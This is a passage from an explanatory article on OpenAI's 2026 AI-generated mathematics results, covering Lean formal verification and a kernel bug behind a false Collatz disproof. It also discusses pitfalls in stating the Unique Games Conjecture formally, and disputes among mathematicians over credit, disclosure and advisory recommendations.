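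A program called comparator guards against this. According to Reservoir, Lean's package directory, it takes a challenge file, which contains the theorem with "sorry" in place of a proof, and a solution file, which contains the same theorem with a real proof. Comparator checks that the two statements agree and that the proof uses only permitted axioms. A person can then read the short challenge file and ignore the solution. In December 2025, Rute thought comparator was at best in beta. The Lean Language Reference now recommends it for any proof that might be malicious, and OpenAI's repository contains a folder of challenge files.

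### A false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

Buzzard's last question became urgent on 25 July 2026, when Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, written with the help of AI, that contained no "sorry" and that Lean accepted. The conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually leads to 1 if one repeatedly halves even numbers and replaces each odd number n by 3n + 1. Starting from 6, for example, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1.

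The proof exploited a bug in the kernel. Lean users can define new types of data, including nested ones, such as a tree in which every branch holds a list of smaller trees. For a nested type, the kernel generates an auxiliary type. This step dropped some parameters, and the kernel never checked them, so an expression of the wrong type could go unnoticed and be used to prove a contradiction. Every statement follows from a contradiction, so the same bug could have been used to "prove" the Collatz conjecture as well.

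Lean's usual front end would have caught the error, but the code passed its definition directly to the kernel. On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short example and reported it. Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour later.

The false proof also passed nanoda, an independent checker that Chris Bailey wrote in another programming language. Nanoda checked the place that the official kernel skipped, but an unrelated bug let this expression through. Its developers had already fixed that bug, and the Collatz code passed only a version from a week earlier. De Moura concludes that independent checkers still help, because the false proof needed a different bug in each program, but that users must keep both up to date.

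Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, was less impressed, noting that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. He also criticized Lean for building so much into the kernel instead of deriving it from a few basic rules. But he pointed out that people have found similar bugs in other proof assistants, including Isabelle.

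Two days later, de Moura reported some evidence in favor of independent checkers. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had used an AI system specialized in cybersecurity to search the Lean kernel for other mistakes. It found several, and nanoda caught all of them. This only partly answers Paulson, because the mistakes came from a deliberate search and not from a false theorem that someone had believed.

In October, Lean's developers made such checks much easier. In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026), de Moura describes a command that rechecks a project with the official kernel and four others. One of the four, con-leche, has a formal proof that it can never accept a contradiction, provided set theory is consistent. Anthropic's Claude wrote both the kernel and the proof under close human supervision. The official kernel checked that proof, so the argument is slightly circular. A bug in Lean's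 compiler could also still affect con-leche, though a translation into Rust reduces this risk. Con-leche checks all of Mathlib, Lean's main library of 2.5 million lines, in about 100 seconds. De Moura warns that the external kernels do not yet scale to the largest projects, some of which have more than 50 million lines.

### What a faithful statement of the conjecture needs

The Unique Games Conjecture is short enough to check by hand. A formal version should amount to this:

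> For all ε > 0 and δ > 0, there is a number k and a polynomial-time algorithm that turns every 3-SAT formula into a unique game with k labels. The game has value at least 1 − ε if the formula is satisfiable and at most δ if it is not.

This statement must use the usual definitions of unique games, value and 3-SAT formulas. "Polynomial-time" must refer to an ordinary model of computation, such as a Turing machine, that reads the formula as a string of symbols and writes the game as another string.

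The order of "for all" and "there is" is easy to get wrong. The number k may depend on ε and δ but not on the formula, and the same algorithm has to work for every formula. The table lists some possible mistakes and their effects.

| Mistake in the formal statement | Effect |
|---|---|
| The rules on the edges need not be permutations | The theorem follows from the known hardness of Label Cover |
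| In the bad case, some labelling (instead of every labelling) satisfies at most δ | Trivial, because a game with a single edge has both a perfect labelling and one that satisfies nothing |
| One k has to work for every δ | False, because every game has value at least 1/k |
| k may grow with the formula | Weaker, and the reduction to Max-Cut no longer runs in polynomial time |
| ε may be 0 | The theorem would imply P = NP |
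| Clauses have at most two variables | Trivial, because a fast algorithm can solve such formulas |
| The algorithm may take any amount of time | Trivial, as shown below |

The last mistake is the easiest to overlook, because the statement still looks right without the words "polynomial-time". Suppose ε = δ = 0.01, and take k = 100, with the numbers from 0 to 99 as labels. Two small games are enough for the proof:

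- The good game has two vertices, x and y, and one edge with the rule y = x. Giving both vertices the label 0 satisfies it, so the value is 1.
- The bad game also has two vertices but 100 edges between them, with the rules y = x, y = x + 1, y = x + 2 and so on up to y = x + 99, all modulo 100. Whatever labels x and y have, their difference matches exactly one of these rules, so the value is 1/100.

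Given a formula, the reduction tries every assignment of true and false to its variables. If one of them satisfies the formula, the reduction outputs the good game, which has value 1. Otherwise it outputs the bad game, which has value 0.01. These are the values required by the statement. For other values of δ, one can replace 100 with any whole number that is at least 1/δ.

A reduction that tries every assignment and then outputs a good or bad game proves nothing about unique games, because it has solved 3-SAT by itself. With 100 variables, it may have to try about 1.3 × 10³⁰ assignments. In Lean, the reduction would not need to search, because one can define a function as "the good game if the formula is satisfiable, and the bad game if not" without giving any way to compute it. The whole proof using such a function might take a page.

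The polynomial-time condition excludes this argument unless P equals NP, since a fast algorithm that chose correctly between the two games would solve 3-SAT. But the condition works only if the encoding is reasonable. If the formal statement represented a formula with n variables by its truth table, which lists the result for each of the 2ⁿ assignments, an algorithm could search the table for a "true" in time proportional to the input's length, and the trivial reduction would count as fast.

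A reader should also check that the game's vertices, edges and permutations can be recovered from the output string by routine steps. Otherwise, a string could stand for "the good game if this formula is satisfiable, and the bad game if not", and the reduction could simply copy the formula.

### The Lean proof of the conjecture

The written proof relies on several older theorems, including the PCP theorem and the theorem of Khot, Minzer and Safra on Grassmann graphs. A formalization can either prove these theorems too or assume them. If it assumed the PCP theorem, the assumption would appear in the list of axioms or as a condition in the formal statement, which would begin "if the PCP theorem is true". This would cast little doubt on the conjecture, since experts have known the PCP theorem for more than 30 years, but the Lean proof would then depend on that theorem's written proof.

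OpenAI's Lean code includes a proof of a PCP theorem, so it shouldn't need to assume one. The theorem on Grassmann graphs needs the same check of axioms and conditions, because most of the soundness argument depends on it and its proof is long.

The proof of the PCP theorem is also evidence that the formal statement is not the trivial one described above, which could have been proved in a page without formalizing one of the hardest theorems in the field. Buzzard makes a similar point about the classification of finite simple groups. He thinks the strongest evidence that its formal statement is right is that Axiom's code proves it. An error in the definition of one of the groups would probably have made the statement false and therefore impossible to prove.

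It is less clear which of the companion papers the code covers. The *OpenAI Math Collection* gives Lean badges to whole families of papers, and a badge shows only that some of the family has been formalized. The family for the conjecture also contains the direct proofs for Max-Cut and three other problems. For Max-Cut, the uncertainty makes little practical difference, because the 0.878 limit also follows from the conjecture and older published work.

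OpenAI provided a more useful guide for its release of ten results in August. *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, by noze, describes a file that lists twelve main theorems, with each one's name in the Lean code, its location and the axioms it uses. A reader could therefore check twelve statements instead of 249 pages. The file also gave the review status as "agent-reviewed", meaning that AI agents had done the review.

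Outside experts were cautiously confident about the October release. The day after it, Aaronson wrote that "we're pretty sure" the Unique Games paper contains a proof, and pointed to the Lean certificate. Five weeks later, Buzzard wrote that for many papers in the release, nobody had yet gone through all four of his questions, though he had no reason to believe that any of the checks would fail.

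Szeider has already answered the first question for OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis by comparing the formal statement with the paper. Such a comparison takes far less time than reading a proof, and a complexity theorist who knows Lean could make one for the Unique Games Conjecture.

Some mathematicians want more than formal verification. In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), Benjamin Friedman writes that he believes claims Lean has verified, but calls this "basically an appeal to authority". He does not think he knows a result is true until he has studied the proof and convinced himself. Still, anyone with a large enough computer can repeat the kernel's check, which they cannot do with an expert's opinion.

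### Results without Lean code

OpenAI's October release contained 722 papers on 372 problems, and Buzzard estimates that about 45 percent of the papers came with some Lean code. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that formal proofs accompanied about a third of the results. The two figures may differ because some of the code doesn't cover the main theorem. Subtracting the 38 such cases from Buzzard's 290 theorems leaves 252, or about 35 percent of 722.

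For the other papers, the only safeguard is careful reading. On 7 October, the day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that the error invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two relied on. None of the three had a Lean version. A kernel catches this kind of mistake because it rejects any step that wrongly changes a sign.

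Three of the roughly 400 papers without Lean code had been withdrawn. This low rate is weak evidence that few errors remain, because few people could have read many of the papers closely by then.

Papers by people contain errors too. Axiom says that it found 96 errors in 47 published papers while formalizing the classification of finite simple groups, and that all of them were minor and correctable. Formalization has become much faster. Anthropic's agents took 11 days to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem in September 2026, and by November they could do it in 30 hours. More of OpenAI's unformalized manuscripts may therefore soon get Lean proofs or turn out to have gaps.

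But even a perfect formalization can't show that a result is new. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a vice president at OpenAI, announced on social media that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems of Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who runs the website that lists these problems, called this a misrepresentation, because the model had found the solutions in published papers. Bloom's website listed a problem as "open" if he didn't know of a solution. Weil deleted his post. Finding those papers was useful, but Lean would have accepted a formal version of each solution even though it was old. The Unique Games Conjecture doesn't carry this risk, because specialists had followed every attempt to prove it for 24 years.

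### Questions to ask about the next claim

The following order starts with the questions that take the least work:

1. Did someone already publish the result? A specialist or a thorough literature search can often answer this within hours.
2. Is there Lean code, and does its main theorem match the paper's main theorem or only a step towards it?
3. Which axioms does the theorem use, and does its statement contain extra conditions, such as an older theorem that the code assumes?
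4. Do the definitions mean what a specialist would expect? For a hardness result, start with the polynomial-time condition and the encodings, and try to prove the formal statement by a trivial construction.
5. Has someone outside the company compiled the code and rechecked it with current versions of at least two kernels?
6. If there is no Lean code, which experts have read the whole argument, and which other unchecked papers does it depend on?

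## What do these results show about AI, and what do mathematicians dispute?

On 21 September 2026, OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* announced that a new internal model had resolved the Navier–Stokes problem about fluid flow and more than 100 other long-standing open problems. The same model, which the company started training on 28 August, proved the Unique Games Conjecture. The paper containing the proof is dated 26 days after training began, but if a rumour Dor Minzer heard on 11 September was accurate, the proof existed within two weeks of that date.

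### How the model produced the results

OpenAI used an unreleased general-purpose model. According to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026), the company says that almost all of the 372 results came from a single AI agent given a single prompt. The average result took as much computing as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, a paid version of OpenAI's chatbot. Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that this costs between $100 and $1,000, which is too little to pay for the swarms of 10,000 agents that OpenAI had used before. OpenAI says that at least one result, its theorem on the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, which govern how the prime numbers are spaced, did not come from the standard procedure.

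The model tried about 4,000 problems and produced a result for about 9 percent of them. OpenAI counts 63 percent of the results as full solutions and another 27 percent as solutions of special cases. By that count, the model fully solved about 6 percent of the problems it tried.

The three-hour average doesn't include failed attempts, and there were nearly 11 attempts for every result. If failed attempts took as long as successful ones, each result required about 32 hours of ChatGPT Pro, which would cost between $1,100 and $11,000 by the same rough estimate. That is still far less than a researcher's salary for a year of work on one problem.

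OpenAI published the prompt and a summary of the model's reasoning for only ten results, including this one. The Unique Games prompt concerned the semidefinite threshold for CSPs, not the conjecture itself.

Leech and colleagues object to OpenAI calling the summaries "reasoning traces". A summary can leave out failed approaches, so it is weak evidence of how directly the model found the proof. The three-hour average covers the whole release, so we can't infer from it how long this run took.

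### Earlier work, success rates and repeat runs

The proof shows that a model can find a long, new argument for a central conjecture that specialists had studied for 24 years, but not that a model could have developed the surrounding theory. The model supplied the missing step, a nonlinear gadget. Most of the theory around it comes from the researchers who proved the 2-to-2 theorem in 2018.

Other mathematicians recognized their own ideas in the release. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer describes a trick he had used several times, which replaces one kind of geometric space with an object from another branch of mathematics. OpenAI's solutions to two problems that he considers completely unrelated used the trick and two papers based on it. He called the solutions "deeply creative" and wrote that he was stunned. Both people and models can borrow a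 method and still be original. Fei, Minzer and Wang also built their 4-to-1 theorem on the 2018 work.

It is harder to say how often the model would succeed on comparable problems. An earlier OpenAI announcement gave a success rate of 45 percent, five times the October figure, but the difference may reflect which problems the company chose. The October results include 90 of the 500 problems that AI systems ranked as the most important open problems in mathematics. The model tried at most 500 of these, so it got a result on at least 18 percent of the ones it tried. That is about twice the overall rate, so famous problems were apparently not harder for it than obscure ones. None of these figures is specific to hardness of approximation.

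Outsiders could not repeat the run when OpenAI published it, because they didn't have the model. Access alone would not make a repeat conclusive, because the proof has been public since 6 October and may be in the training data of later models. A fair test needs many runs of a model with no internet connection and only training data from before that date. If each run had a 9 percent chance of success, for example, ten runs would all fail 39 percent of the time.

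This uncertainty affects only claims about the model. The theorem doesn't depend on whether anyone can produce the proof a second time, just as it wouldn't depend on whether a human author remembered how they got the idea.

### Does a proof that few can read advance the field?

For many purposes, knowing that the conjecture is true is enough. Someone looking for a fast algorithm with ratio 1.9 for Vertex Cover can stop, and authors who assumed the conjecture can drop the assumption. The Oxford mathematician András Juhász argues in Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026) that the goal should be to enlarge public knowledge and understanding of mathematics, whether the discoveries come from people, AI or both. He sees no reason to preserve unsolved problems just to protect a familiar way of working.

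Dana Moshkovitz complained that the paper was impossible to read without AI help, but she also wrote to her husband, Aaronson, that "there's a lot for us to learn from the aliens." She imagined mathematics becoming heavenly for people with creative ideas that AI could check and carry out. Aaronson added that she could feel vindicated, since she had never doubted the conjecture while many of her colleagues had.

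OpenAI's August proof about quantum games starts where Henry Yuen's 2016 paper stopped, so few people were better prepared to read it. Yuen thought he might be able to check all the calculations in an afternoon, but he would still not know why anyone would have tried this approach or what else it could prove. He spent about an hour asking ChatGPT such questions and found the answers frustrating. He wrote that the Lean version gave him no understanding at all.

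The history of the Unique Games Conjecture supports him. While trying to use or prove it, researchers found the Majority Is Stablest theorem and a counterexample to the Goemans–Linial conjecture, and both would have been valuable even if the Unique Games Conjecture had been false. A machine that only answered "yes" in 2005 would not have given them either result. The new gadget may have other uses, for instance against the Small Set Expansion Hypothesis, but someone has to understand it first. On 7 October, Aaronson wrote that apparently almost none of the proofs in the release had yet been understood by any human.

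OpenAI has largely conceded that its manuscripts still have to be turned into scientific understanding. Its *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, which announced three further discoveries on 26 October, calls them "a form of raw research data". Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI maths release*, reported that mathematicians advising OpenAI had already called the 6 October release "the beginning, not the completion". The remaining disagreement is mostly about who should turn the manuscripts into understanding.

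The Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), a panel of nine mathematicians that includes Timothy Gowers, Martin Hairer and Edward Witten, thinks the companies should do the first part of the job. AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) says that language models can easily improve the first draft of a proof, so a company should have a model rewrite each proof as a conventional paper, with a friendly introduction and precise statements, before mathematicians have to deal with it.

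Volunteers have taken on much of this task for the October papers. Abhinav Nellore, Johannes Schmitt, Soledad Villar and Rachel Ward run the project oai-math-revised, which they announced on Terence Tao's blog. It collects improved write-ups in a public repository with a website for browsing them. The organizers are also recruiting administrators and reviewers for each subject category in OpenAI's overview.

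Such a project needs people with months to spare, and universities have rarely rewarded mathematicians for explaining someone else's proof. In late October, 32 mathematicians from universities, government and industry met at Harvard to discuss this and related problems. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) recommends that academic incentives change as the relative value of different kinds of work changes. It also calls for publication formats that suit exposition and credit for participants in large collaborations. Unless departments act on this, a young researcher who explains the Unique Games proof will have less to show a hiring committee than one who proves a minor new result.

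### Who deserves the credit?

Minzer and his co-authors released their 4-to-1 paper early because of a rumour. They could not know what OpenAI's model had proved or when the company would publish it. Mathematicians have always raced one another, but a human rival usually needs years, and gives talks and posts partial results along the way, while a company can try thousands of problems within weeks.

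Henry Wilton, another contributor to Proofs and Prompts, calls open problems a resource that the community built over decades or even centuries. They give research its structure and long-term goals, and their value comes from mathematicians. In his view, OpenAI is using up this resource for its own financial benefit, with models that learned to reason from papers that mathematicians had made available for free. Henry Bradford is more worried that bright young people may no longer have a reason to spend the years it takes to become good enough to contribute to the subject.

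Mathematicians who develop ideas with a company's model now also have to trust the company not to use those ideas. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) describes a dispute over the Navier–Stokes proof. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had been doing closely related research. Buckmaster publicly asked whether OpenAI had rushed into a direction it learned about from them, and whether private material from Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, could have played a role. He also alleged that an OpenAI researcher wanted Alpöge removed from the list of authors because Alpöge worked for a competitor. OpenAI says it did not access the two researchers' specific user data.

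One argument for the companies is that nobody owns an open problem. If OpenAI had held back its proof until Minzer's group was ready, hundreds of other researchers would have kept working without knowing the conjecture was settled. Early release can save a doctoral student from spending years on a question that a machine has already resolved. AGMAI also wants companies to release significant results as soon as possible.

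OpenAI argued in August that attribution should reflect how a result came about. In its view, naming a person as the author of a proof that came wholly from a model would give readers a false picture of what the model had done and of what human intellectual work is. The company itself took responsibility for the correctness of the August proofs. Wilton thinks that papers without named authors imply that mathematics is no longer a human endeavour. However, AGMAI describes a standard under which authors understand their paper's argument, have verified it themselves and answer for its content. Nobody met that standard for the Unique Games paper when it appeared, so leaving out human authors was the more honest choice.

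How to credit the ideas inside the paper is a separate question. AGMAI asks companies to search the literature and cite whoever first introduced an idea, even if the model rediscovered it independently. Moshkovitz found the citations in the Unique Games paper "often irrelevant and confusing". Better references would show how much of the proof came from Khot, Minzer, Safra and their colleagues, though they would not have helped anyone prove the conjecture first. OpenAI could easily have provided them, and its critics are clearly right on this point.

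### What should laboratories disclose?

OpenAI had asked some of AGMAI's later members about setting up an external advisory board, but they instead founded AGMAI as an independent group at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. Hairer (2026), in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, traces the initiative to OpenAI's response to a protest statement by mathematicians, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. The members are unpaid, and AGMAI stresses that it has no decision-making power at any company.

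The group asked mathematicians what a responsible release would look like and received more than 600 replies. It published its recommendations on 29 September, one week before OpenAI's release. OpenAI said it had drawn on them, and the table shows how closely the release followed them.

| AGMAI's recommendation | OpenAI's release of 6 October |
|---|---|
| For each result, publish the model's name, the prompts, a summary of its reasoning, the time and the cost | Prompts and summaries for ten results, and an average computing time |
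| Report how many comparable problems the model failed to solve, and how the company chose the problems | The number of attempted problems |
| Rewrite the proofs in a conventional style and add missing citations before release | A promise to do better in future releases |
| Use a repository that no AI company controls | OpenAI's own GitHub repository, while it explores alternatives |
| Formalize the proofs as far as possible | Lean versions of many results, with more to follow |
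| Pay for work on understanding the results, through independent nonprofit institutions | A promise to fund workshops, conferences and special programmes |
| Stop testing advanced problems on models that outsiders cannot use | A defence of continued testing |

The scientific argument for disclosing failures is that, without them, nobody can tell a model that solves most problems of a given kind from one that solved a few by luck. Wilton considers information about selection and failure rates necessary for any serious discussion of these tools. After the August results, Willison (2026) complained that OpenAI didn't say how many problems it had spent money on without solving. The October figure of 4,000 problems addresses that complaint, but it is only a total.

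A list of the failed problems would also help mathematicians directly. Researchers would like to know, for example, whether the model tried to prove the Small Set Expansion Hypothesis and, if so, where the attempt failed. The list could also help a student avoid a dead end or choose a problem where human work is still likely to matter.

Publishing the model's full reasoning could help a company's competitors train their own models, and carefully documenting 372 results takes time, which conflicts with AGMAI's wish for a quick release. These concerns give some reason to withhold the raw reasoning but little reason to withhold the prompts or a list of attempted problems, since OpenAI has already published ten sets of prompts.

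The two sides disagree most about AGMAI's last recommendation. The group says it does not endorse testing advanced problems on proprietary models. When only one company has the strongest model, outside researchers can neither examine its abilities nor use it in their own work. OpenAI replied that testing internal models on mathematics and other sciences helps it develop tools for those fields, and that it was working to release the model behind the results. Aaronson described the October release as following the advisory group's recommendation, which is true of the decision to publish existing results, but the group had also asked OpenAI to stop producing results in this way.

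OpenAI changed its procedure for the three discoveries of 26 October. It asked outside experts to act as "shepherds", who would organize groups to understand the results and advise on how to release them. The shepherds recommended a different approach in each field. OpenAI published the proof of the Kakeya conjecture, a problem in geometry, and left mathematicians to organize their own efforts to understand it. It planned an outside group to interpret the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. It held back the physics result until outside experts had decided how to publish it.

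凤凰网's *OpenAI宣布三项重大科学突破，科研界却不满其成果发布方式* (2026), which summarizes interviews by The Verge, reports that many researchers took the discoveries seriously but were growing tired of OpenAI's conduct. Some asked why OpenAI should choose the experts who control the process. AGMAI had already warned against this in September, writing that the community, not AI labs, should lead the development of human understanding. In OpenAI's defence, somebody has to contact the first readers of an unpublished result, and the shepherds persuaded the company to use three different release plans. But an existing institution could choose the experts and arouse less suspicion, and AGMAI recommends using existing institutions to distribute money.

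On 16 November, OpenAI's *Broadening access to AI for scientists* announced free access to ChatGPT for up to 200,000 researchers worldwide. The next round has 50,000 grants, each also covering up to two collaborators. By default, OpenAI does not train its models on data shared through the programme, which addresses the fear that a company might learn from its users' unpublished ideas. But the programme doesn't give researchers access to the internal models that OpenAI tests on open problems before anyone else can use them.
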